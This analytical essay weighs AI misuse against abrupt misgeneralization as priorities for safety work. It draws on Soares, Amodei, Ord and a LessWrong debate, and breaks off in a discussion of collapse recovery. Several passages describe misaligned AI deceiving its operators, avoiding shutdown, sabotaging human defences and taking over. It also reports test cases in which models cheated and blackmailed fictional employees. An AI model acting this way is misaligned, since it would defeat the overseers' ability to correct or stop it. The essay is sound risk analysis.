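# Whether AI misuse should be dealt with before abrupt misgeneralization because it arrives first

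## Misuse, abrupt misgeneralization and two senses of "first"

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe if a person used it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It could also do so by acting on aims that nobody meant it to have, with enough skill that people could not stop it. People who work on AI safety disagree about which danger should get attention first. One common answer, the misuse-first view, is that misuse requires less capable AI, so it will arrive earlier and society should deal with it earlier. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate in 2023 that the dangers would arrive in that order. Critics reply that the world can recover from most attacks of this kind, and that a failure of the AI systems themselves matters just as much even if it comes later.

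### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the AI company Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, describes a mild case in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, though no one had intended it to make threats.

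Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ. To prevent misuse, a developer guards the model against theft, limits access to vetted users, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and watches for people who try anyway. Keeping outsiders away does little against misalignment, where the danger comes from the system itself. The developer then needs ways to check work that people cannot easily judge, and has to treat the system as an untrusted insider in case training has failed. The categories can overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of it. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed dropping the distinction altogether.

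The chatbot's threats show that misalignment in the broad sense already exists. The misuse-first view holds that one severe form of it, abrupt misgeneralization, will come later than misuse. This is a sudden failure in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its trained aims do not. Researchers have produced the underlying pattern on a small scale. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still find its way around, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Training had never separated "get the coin" from "go to that place", and the agent had learned the second. The experiment supports only part of the larger worry, because nothing about it was sudden or dangerous.

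### Soares's "sharp left turn"

The best-known account of sudden and dangerous misgeneralization is *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Soares guesses that some team's AI system will at some point begin to perform well far outside the situations it was trained on. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. It would probably need no specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. At the same moment, its good behaviour would turn out to have been shallow. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

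Soares argues that a system's abilities should generalize further than its aims because of an asymmetry in what training teaches. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every count of apples. A system that has some of this structure tends to acquire more of it, so Soares describes good capabilities as forming something like an "attractor well". This doesn't determine what the system uses its abilities for, and no comparable force pulls its aims towards the ones its developers would choose.

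Growing competence also undermines earlier safety training. A system can achieve almost nothing once it is switched off, so one that reasons well about nearly any aim has grounds to avoid shutdown. Its reasoning then conflicts with its training to accept shutdown. Soares illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which uses games and simulations to train its systems to follow objectives in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the turn, the training against wishful thinking still works, because avoiding wishful thinking is part of reasoning well. The training to accept shutdown fails, and the system starts to deceive its operators where that is useful.

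The central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for one result, passing on their genes, by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these desires rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares bases his expectation of speed on the same history. Natural selection ran continuously, yet performance rose sharply once humans appeared. With machines, humans far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Steady pressure to improve can therefore produce a sudden gain when general intelligence arrives. Soares does not think an AI system has to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans pulled ahead without being able to redesign their brains. The aims fail "in the same stroke" because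 an aim that merely coincides with the intended one looks identical to it until the system can do things far outside its training.

This argument relies heavily on one historical case. Soares lists some common replies (natural selection was not a very intelligent designer, humans may not stand so far above the evolutionary trend, culture may have made the difference) but declines to debate them in the post. In a comment, Ngo asked for a closer look at how AI training differs from evolution, since any solution will exploit one of the differences. He also questioned the timing. Accurate reasoning and the coherent pursuit of goals may share a deep structure, but so do matter and energy, and people who control enormous amounts of energy still cannot turn it into human-sized piles of matter. AI systems might likewise become superhuman scientists well before they pursue goals coherently enough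 to resist shutdown. If so, people would have very capable help in the meantime.

Soares admits that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects for his view, which is inconvenient because sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He is not reassured when an AI system answers moral questions well, though he says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, compares his claim with the opposite one, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision the AI system has.

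Google DeepMind's strategy rests on a different expectation about speed. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump sharply while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They allow that progress could be extremely fast by the calendar if AI systems take over AI research, but they assume it will not skip the intermediate levels at which developers could test and correct their methods. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Developers who share this assumption can plan for the next few levels of capability and learn as they go, but they cannot count on that chance if they share Soares's expectation instead.

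### A forecast and a piece of advice

"Misuse comes first" combines two claims. One is a forecast that seriously harmful misuse becomes possible at a lower level of AI capability than abrupt misgeneralization. A reason to believe this is that a human attacker already intends the harm and can do much of the work, so the AI system only has to supply what the attacker lacks, whereas in Soares's scenario the system does nearly everything itself.

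The record up to the end of 2025 fits the forecast. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control, since agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes misuse and criminal risks as "already more pronounced" in both capabilities and incidents. However, incident records don't cover the two risks equally well, because fraud and hacking produce many small entries, while a failure of the kind Soares fears might produce none until it happened.

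Even if misuse becomes a risk at a lower capability level than abrupt misgeneralization, it won't necessarily come long before it. If AI capabilities increase slowly, years may separate the first serious misuse from the first risk of abrupt misgeneralization. But a sudden jump could take an AI system past both levels at nearly the same time.

The other claim is advice that misuse should get attention earlier because it arrives earlier. Suppose a household learns in early September that its gutter will overflow in the autumn rain and its boiler will fail in January, and that the replacement boiler part takes four months to arrive. Although the gutter problem comes first, the household should order the boiler part today, because a damp wall will dry out and a missed order means weeks without heat. Even with the same dates, the household might as well start with the gutter if the part took only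 a week to arrive, or if no engineer could identify the fault until the cold weather set in.

So the forecast alone isn't enough to support the advice. The advice also depends on how bad each problem would be, how long preparation takes, whether work done now would help and how many people are already working on each. Soares focuses on that last question in a follow-up post, where he goes through a range of research proposals to explain why he thinks the problem is neglected.

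### Existential and recoverable catastrophes

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), distinguishes extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and from an inescapable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described the dystopia as "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

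A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster after which civilization can rebuild, however many people it kills. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all the history that might have followed. Bostrom adds that one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilization. Anyone who claims that such a collapse would be permanent therefore needs to explain why civilization would not recover.

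By these definitions, misuse can be existential, since someone could use AI to create a pathogen that kills everyone or to entrench a regime that no one can remove. A misaligned AI system could also do only minor damage that its operators quickly repair. Whether misuse mostly leads to recoverable catastrophes and abrupt misgeneralization to existential ones is therefore an empirical question.

Ord told Fitch that humanity has done well by trial and error, but that existential catastrophes do not allow it because there is no next time. After a recoverable catastrophe, people can study what went wrong and build better defences, however terrible the first one was. Bostrom grants that people can reduce some small existential risks today, but he holds that it is more important to build the capacity to handle the larger ones he expects later in the century, so his policy advice does not rank risks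 by how soon they arrive.

### Where the next hour or dollar goes

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to stop all work on either danger. The practical question is where the next hour of work or the next dollar should go, which isn't necessarily to the larger danger. A funder might think that misuse deserves more of the total spending and still give the next grant to misgeneralization because so few people work on it. Work on the two dangers can also conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) regard both risks as severe and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

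"Attention" also covers several activities. A company about to release a model that could help a novice make a weapon needs safeguards before the release date, even if a different failure might occur some years later. A researcher choosing a problem that will take ten years is like the household with the slow boiler part, and has much less reason to start with the risk that arrives soonest.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. Some of the evidence about misuse has come in, but on Soares's account, a government that waits for clear warning of abrupt misgeneralization may not get it in time. Technical research cannot replace these decisions. Shah and colleagues call it "only half of the picture" and want broad agreement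 on standards, so that competition does not push companies to cut back on safety. A person could therefore, without contradiction, tell a company to put its misuse safeguards first and a doctoral student to work on misgeneralization.

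## The case for dealing with misuse first

Dario Amodei made the case for dealing with misuse first to legislators who were deciding what AI companies should have to test for. He relied on a forecast about biological weapons, which was based on a claim about how little an attacker needs from an AI system. A separate argument, made on an online forum, is that misalignment can only matter if humanity first survives misuse.

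### Amodei's advice to the US Senate

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023 to a Senate subcommittee considering how to regulate AI. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorts the risks into three time ranges. Short-term risks, including invasions of privacy, copyright disputes, biased or false output and propaganda, already existed or soon would. He expected the medium-term risks in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, particularly in biology. The long-term risks, which he did not date, would come as AI systems gained autonomy and more power to act directly in the world. At the extreme, a sufficiently powerful system without safeguards might threaten all of humanity.

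The biology forecast came from a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts of whether AI systems could fill in the harder steps of making a biological weapon, which require specialist knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei told the senators that if progress continued on the same trend, there was a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

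His confidence about the pace rested on three growth rates. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and training algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. Such a figure can show that AI systems will soon be much more capable, but not when one will be able to coach somebody through a particular laboratory step. His estimate of two to three years was therefore partly a judgement that only later tests could confirm.

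Amodei asked Congress to keep advanced chips and trained models out of the wrong hands, require safety tests for new models, and fund research on how to test them. He wanted the tests to give top priority to national security risks, such as the misuse of biology, because of their "mix of imminence and severity". Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that he called the combination "alarming" at the hearing.

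Amodei ranked the risks by both severity and timing. He put medium-term misuse ahead of the long-term risks because it was closer, though they might be more severe. Bias and copyright disputes had already arrived, but he did not consider them severe enough to put first. A change in his estimate of either severity or timing could change the order.

He did not dismiss the long-term risks either. He called them "at least potentially real", noted that he had signed a public statement about them, and wanted the new tests to measure whether autonomous systems could escape control. But he thought such abstract and distant risks were hard to approach through policy, and suggested it might be best to address them indirectly, by working on nearer risks as practice. This was advice about what a legislature should do in 2023, and it doesn't settle what a researcher should study. Anthropic was already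 working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, partly with the long-term risks in mind.

### What an attacker needs from an AI system

A person who sets out to make a biological weapon already has the intention, and can choose a target, rent a room, order equipment, handle samples and hide what they are doing. Most people who might want to do this lack the expertise, including the practical knowledge a trained biologist uses to work out why an experiment has failed. An AI system could make a hopeless plan workable by supplying only that expertise. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that an AI system could guide someone of average ability through the whole process over weeks or months, helping whenever a step went wrong, as technical support would.

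An AI system acting alone would need an aim that conflicted with what people wanted, and would have to keep that aim through a long series of actions. It would need money, computing power and a way to act in the physical world, although Amodei points out that it could take control of existing robots or pay people to act for it. It would also have to hide its intentions from operators who could inspect it and switch it off, and eventually overcome everyone who resisted. Amodei's takeover scenario involves a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. By contrast, the attacker in his example of biological misuse needs only one AI system to teach them patiently.

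*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a LessWrong post from before the release of GPT-4, gives another reason to expect misuse first. It argues that misalignment mainly becomes a problem when people can no longer check what an AI system produces. Nobody seriously worries that an image generator is hiding hypnotic messages in its pictures to make everyone breed cats, though this is possible in theory, because the generator has no representation of such a scheme and no ability to carry it out. But people can do harm with the same generator straight away. DALL-E blocked pictures of famous people and pornography, which the post notes were among the first things people made with Stable Diffusion, a similar system that soon became widely available.

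In the discussion under the post, one participant made a more general version of this argument, imagining somebody who tells every new AI model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. If a model could do this after an innocent instruction, it could presumably do it on request, and probably a little earlier, because the request would give it the aim. This supports the claim that misuse requires no more capability than misalignment, but it doesn't establish that there will be much time between them. Another participant replied that this kind of misuse would become possible very close to when misalignment became dangerous anyway, so preventing it would not gain much time.

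One extreme form of misuse that Amodei discusses is the creation of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things. Existing enzymes might be unable to break them down, so in the worst case they could spread without limit and destroy all life on Earth. A report accompanying a 2024 warning by prominent scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks AI could shorten that time, but only if it were far more capable than any AI available when he wrote. An attacker who wanted to spread a known pathogen would need much less help. The argument that AI could supply the expertise attackers lack is therefore convincing for attacks that a person can almost carry out already, but weaker for attacks that could kill everybody.

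Which problem arrives first also depends on who has access to the model. A company trains and tests its newest model before any customer can use it. If the model's aims misgeneralized during those tests, this would happen before any outsider could misuse that model, even if misuse required less capability. Criminals may have to wait until the company releases the model, someone steals it or another developer publishes a comparable one.

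### Motive and ability

Large-scale killing requires both the motive and the ability, and Amodei thinks few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people, but probably cannot make a biological weapon. If AI gives the loner the molecular biologist's skills, it removes this protection by breaking what Amodei describes as the correlation between ability and motive.

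Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would release a plague if they could, and that 10,000 people know how. If willingness and knowledge are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gives the ability to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 100, even though nobody has become more violent. If skilled people are less likely than others to want mass murder, as Amodei suspects, the number before AI is even smaller and the increase is larger.

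Amodei gives three cases of people who had both the skill and the motive to do serious harm. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked on biological defence, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent. Aum had a member with training in virology, Seiichi Endo, who tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise and resources. Amodei thinks this failure shows how much the difficulty of the work used to protect people, and he believes that the barrier is now much lower.

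Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's view that most people who want to kill lack the ability to carry out difficult attacks. He answers that only capable people succeed at such attacks, so the successful attackers would be capable even if most people who want to kill are not. He compares these attacks with crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, and predicts that less able people would start to carry out biological attacks too if AI removed the need for skill. His explanation is plausible, but it makes the record of past attacks less useful as a test of his view, since that record would contain educated attackers whether or not he was right.

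Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. They might catch the disease themselves, and they would struggle to target particular victims. A laboratory project would not satisfy the military fantasies of many violent people, and most of them might lack the patience for months of careful work, even with an AI system helping at every step. He adds that methods of mass murder seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, but no change in technology explains the shift.

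Amodei does not think this is safe to rely on. Fashions change, and organized terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Future biology may also allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a new motive. Even if very few people want to kill as many others as possible, only one of them would have to succeed. Still, he would bet that a biological attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. He expects the danger to build up across millions of people and several years. "Misuse arrives first" can therefore mean that people become able to carry out an attack or that someone carries one out, and years might pass between the two.

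Waiting for a first attack before acting would be a poor choice, because much of the damage would be done before defenders could respond. Amodei notes that a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and deliver them to enormous numbers of people. He supports better vaccines, air purification and early detection, but expects safeguards that prevent attacks to remain the main defence for now.

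Developers already know how to build some of these safeguards. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has used classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons, which account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. Amodei fears that competitors will leave such programs out to save money, and sees this as a reason for government action. A practical argument for dealing with misuse first is that legislators can require companies to block certain help with pathogens, whereas nobody can yet write a comparable requirement that would reliably keep a system's aims intact as its abilities grow.

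### How Amodei ranked the risks in 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* discusses AI systems acting on their own before it turns to misuse, but this order is not a ranking, and Amodei never says outright which danger is worse. He opens the discussion of misuse by asking readers to suppose that the problem of autonomous AI has been solved, so that they can consider what people would do with obedient systems.

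Among destructive uses of AI, Amodei worries most about biology, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. But he says people should probably worry "substantially more" about someone using AI to seize or hold power than about individuals and small groups using it to destroy. A small group can do great damage where attack is easier than defence, but seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so Amodei focuses on the strongest actors. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own.

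Amodei's greatest worry about misuse complicates the case for dealing with misuse first. He is most alarmed by the possibility of a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove it. In his scenario, a government gets there by controlling the whole AI "country of geniuses", which could also threaten humanity if its own aims were wrong. This type of misuse therefore needs about as much AI capability as an AI takeover does, and it lacks the head start that he gave to biological attacks in 2023.

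Amodei considers misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability. He rejects the idea that AI systems will do only what people ask, since companies have already seen them deceive, cheat and, in tests, blackmail fictional employees. He also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, which he regards as a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. He thinks hidden faults in training are especially likely to cause trouble when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because many more actions, including deception, become available to them. Soares has a similar concern about a sudden change, but Amodei is much less confident that things would go wrong.

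In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei plays this danger down by writing of "autonomy risks" instead of an AI takeover or everyone's death. He also thinks a "country of geniuses" would quickly improve itself, so it makes little sense to plan for years in which its abilities stay roughly the same. If he is right about the speed, a government might have very little time between learning to handle powerful AI that people control and facing AI that nobody could control. Amodei himself expects AI to speed up AI research, which gives this criticism some support.

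In the January essay, Amodei would still handle the two dangers differently in law. He thinks a credible risk of misalignment is enough reason for Anthropic to bear significant costs, but he wants clearer evidence before governments impose detailed rules on companies that don't believe in the risk. For both dangers, he would start with laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and any problems they find. For biological weapons, he thinks the time for more specific laws may be approaching, because companies are learning what the risks are and what governments could reasonably require. Misuse keeps some priority in lawmaking because people understand it better.

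By June 2026 much of that difference had gone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI is a real danger to cybersecurity. He believes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". Misuse still comes first in this sequence, but the danger that was vague and long-term in 2023 is now much closer. He now wants independent testers to check the most powerful models for cybersecurity risks, biological weapons risks, loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research in ways that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, governments could block a model that failed. He doesn't give any of these tests priority.

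He still holds that policy should deal with dangers as they take shape. He argues that early rules can easily aim at the wrong thing, and says Anthropic has seen this repeatedly with its own voluntary safety policy. He therefore thinks governments should make rules for the dangers now emerging and prepare to respond faster to new ones. This principle is more cautious than "misuse first", because it would put misuse first only while misalignment remained harder to define and test for.

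Amodei is not alone in fearing biological misuse. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from July 2026, reports that almost every AI leader the outlet asks in private says an engineered pathogen is the risk that worries them most. The month before, Amodei and the heads of several rival AI efforts, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter about AI-assisted biological weapons. Axios also describes a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. They gave the same figure for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. The survey counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, a threshold far below the point at which humanity could not recover. The results therefore support urgent action against misuse,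 but they are little help in judging whether misuse is the greater existential risk.

### The survival argument

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* tries to make that stronger case. The Future Fund, a philanthropy, had estimated a 15 per cent chance that loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across most kinds of thinking, by 2070. The author replies that progress is gradual, so the world will first get a system that falls slightly short of AGI, called "AGI-1" in the post. Research groups will have such systems first and everybody else soon afterwards, and some of those people will use them to do harm. Humanity will face the 15 per cent risk only if it survives this misuse. The author considers survival the dominant factor and therefore the better investment.

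A participant in the discussion expressed the intuition by asking whether humanity would last long enough for somebody to cause extinction by accident if every person had the power to cause it at will. With billions of people holding that power, humanity almost certainly would not. But the argument depends on how likely AI is to give ordinary people that power before AGI.

Let q be the chance that early misuse causes an existential catastrophe. Humanity then reaches the later danger with probability 1 − q, and the chance of a later misalignment catastrophe is (1 − q) × 15%. The post doesn't give a value for q, so the table shows results for several values.

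| Chance that early misuse is existential (q) | Chance of a later misalignment catastrophe | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.85% | 15.85% |
| 5% | 14.25% | 19.25% |
| 13% | 13.05% | 26.05% |
| 20% | 12.00% | 32.00% |
| 67% | 4.95% | 71.95% |

If q is 1 per cent, accounting for early misuse lowers the later risk by only 0.15 of a percentage point. Misuse becomes the larger risk when q is greater than (1 − q) × 15%, which requires q to exceed 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or about 13 per cent. The author's conclusion could still be right, but it needs evidence that early misuse is that likely to end humanity's prospects, not just that it comes first.

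The threshold falls if misalignment is less dangerous than the Future Fund thought. Someone who puts the later risk at 2 per cent would consider misuse the larger risk once q passed about 2 per cent. Their doubts about misalignment would then account for most of the difference, rather than the fact that misuse comes first.

This calculation also gives no extra weight to preventing a catastrophe that would come earlier. If q is 1 per cent, removing the early danger completely would reduce the total risk from 15.85 to 15 per cent, a reduction of only 0.85 points, because the people saved would still face misalignment. Reducing the later risk from 15 to 14 per cent would lower the total by 0.99 points. Work on misuse could still be the better use of money if it were cheaper or more likely to succeed, but its supporters would have to show this separately.

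The claim that the Future Fund overlooked survival is also doubtful, because the fund's 15 per cent figure applies only to futures in which people develop AGI. If an earlier system had helped someone wipe out humanity, nobody would be left to develop AGI, so the figure already assumes that this did not happen. A permanent dictatorship might be an exception, since it could still build AGI. The proposed correction is more useful for estimating the overall chance of a misalignment catastrophe, which has to allow for futures that end before AGI is developed.

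The main objection came from one commenter, who argued that misuse can prevent humanity from reaching the later danger only if the misuse is itself existential. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would add nothing to q, because the survivors could still build AGI and lose control of it. The commenter did not expect misuse of AI short of superintelligence to be existential. The reply was that somebody could tell each new model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. That misuse would count towards q, though it might become possible only shortly before misalignment was dangerous anyway.

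Elsewhere in the discussion, the author put the overall risk from misalignment "well below 5%". The survival argument alone gives a figure that low only if q is above two thirds (see the last row of the table). The author also expects that solving misuse would make misalignment easier to solve, and that misuse might prove so hard to prevent that governments would slow or stop AI research, as they restricted work on nuclear and biological weapons. If q is 1%, these two effects together would have to remove about two thirds of the remaining risk to bring it down to 5%.

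The two risks are also alternatives to some extent. If people prevent misuse, they learn lessons that help with misalignment, whereas governments stop the research if people fail. Another commenter doubted that preventing misuse would teach these lessons, arguing that developers must be able to control an AI system before they can make it resist a cunning user. A halt to research might only delay AGI until after 2070. The catastrophe would then fall outside the Future Fund's forecast but could still happen, although the extra decades could give researchers time to find a solution.

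The survival argument depends on misuse being both early and existential. The best reasons to expect early misuse involve attackers who need only a little more expertise, such as someone trying to make and spread a known pathogen. Mirror life and a permanent worldwide dictatorship are the examples that could most plausibly end humanity's prospects, but they require much more powerful AI. By the time such systems exist, their own aims may be just as pressing a concern.

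## The reply that a misuse catastrophe can be recovered from

A plague that killed a billion people would still leave most of humanity alive to rebuild and prepare for the next one. Critics of the misuse-first view conclude that misalignment deserves more effort, because a powerful enough AI system with the wrong aims might leave nobody able to do either.

### Why people might recover from an attack but not a takeover

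The argument is that most attackers have few resources. A terrorist group, for example, has limited money, few members and almost every government against it. AI might help it make one terrible weapon, but other people would still control the world's hospitals, armies and laboratories. After an attack, those people could track down the group, develop a vaccine and restrict the materials it used. The next attackers would face better defences. Humanity could survive the danger by trial and error, though the attacks would be dreadful.

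*Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?*, an introductory article on AI risk, calls human civilization "pretty robust". People have often adapted to new technologies and hostile actors better than anyone expected, and even the worst cases have not ruined civilization for good, though some came close. The article argues that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI system would be different because it would try to stop people from interfering with its plans. It could improve itself, invent technology much faster than people and change its plans too quickly for people to follow.

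A virus can evolve, but an AI system that saw the human response as an obstacle could also deliberately undermine it, for example by sabotaging a vaccine factory or by appearing to cooperate until people could no longer resist. This might not require superhuman intelligence. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they worked together. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to a book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicts that if people rush into building smarter-than-human AI, the AI will most likely use up the Earth's resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

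The reply exaggerates the contrast by comparing weak human attackers with a very strong AI system. If a misaligned system were weaker than its operators, they could switch it off, study what went wrong and try again, unless a sudden jump in ability of the kind Soares expects made it stronger than them before they could do so.

People might also have powerful AI systems on their side. *Six thoughts on AI safety* suggests that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, and imagines a world where only a small fraction of AI systems are misaligned. A commenter objected that the aligned systems would need to find a defence in time against every technology that could end humanity. Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with a few very close calls. The same objection applies if people get hold of such technologies, so it makes recovery from misuse look less likely too.

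### Ord's estimates, and what he learned from Covid

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. He put nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. These were best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of 10.

Ord's pandemic figure is the chance that an engineered pandemic permanently ends humanity's prospects, so it excludes a plague that kills a billion people if the survivors rebuild. He therefore thinks some engineered pandemics would be unrecoverable, and he puts the risk from them at a third of the risk from unaligned AI. His numbers support giving misalignment more weight, but they don't justify ignoring misuse on the grounds that humanity would recover. They are only a rough guide to AI misuse, since an engineered pandemic could start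 with a laboratory accident or an attacker who had no help from AI.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the risk estimates had changed much. He thought the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, but he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. Language models had replaced game-playing agents as the leading AI systems. They had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values and did not inherently pursue goals, though he expected people to build agents out of them, as companies have since done. Governments had begun to take the danger from AI seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. Ord also warned that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities.

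Ord's account of Covid is a useful test of the claim that people improve their defences after a disaster. He had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity, and for a few months it partly did. Then the response split along the usual national and political lines. Biosecurity specialists had predicted a period of panic and heavy spending before people lost interest, but Ord thought even the panic never came. Britain spent disappointingly little on preparing for future pandemics, and he considered the US response even worse. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before, even though investigators had not ruled out that Covid escaped from a laboratory.

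The technology did improve. Experts had expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but scientists produced several within a year. Ord is also hopeful about genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in wastewater, and about air filters and germicidal light for shared buildings. These could work against many kinds of pathogen, including engineered ones, and would require little effort from the public.

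Covid therefore gives the reply only partial support. Ord puts the death toll at more than 25 million, yet governments did not make the investments that the next pandemic would require. Defences also have to improve faster than attackers' abilities, and AI may help attackers too.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

A disaster that left survivors could still be existential if they later died out or never rebuilt industry. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher now at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, has studied both possibilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), she says she became interested after studying nuclear war. She found it hard to see how a nuclear winter would kill everybody, but realized she had no idea whether a collapse of civilization would be just as bad.

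In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez examines three cases. For each, she assumes that a collapse has happened and judges whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
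| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, though some experts disagree. If it did, people would at first live on the supplies left in shops and warehouses. Many would die fighting over them, but the rest would have between a year and a decade to learn to feed themselves. Rodriguez expects tens of millions to survive indefinitely. Between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already, and she thinks at least a tenth of them could carry on. She also considers contrary evidence, such as the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 explorers died in the Arctic because they did not know the local Inuit's hunting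 techniques.

The number of separate groups matters as much as the number of people. If *n* groups each independently have a probability *p* of dying out, the chance that all die out is *pⁿ*. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45 per cent, and with eight groups of a million, 92 per cent. But she finds it implausible that such large groups would each face a 99 per cent chance of dying out.

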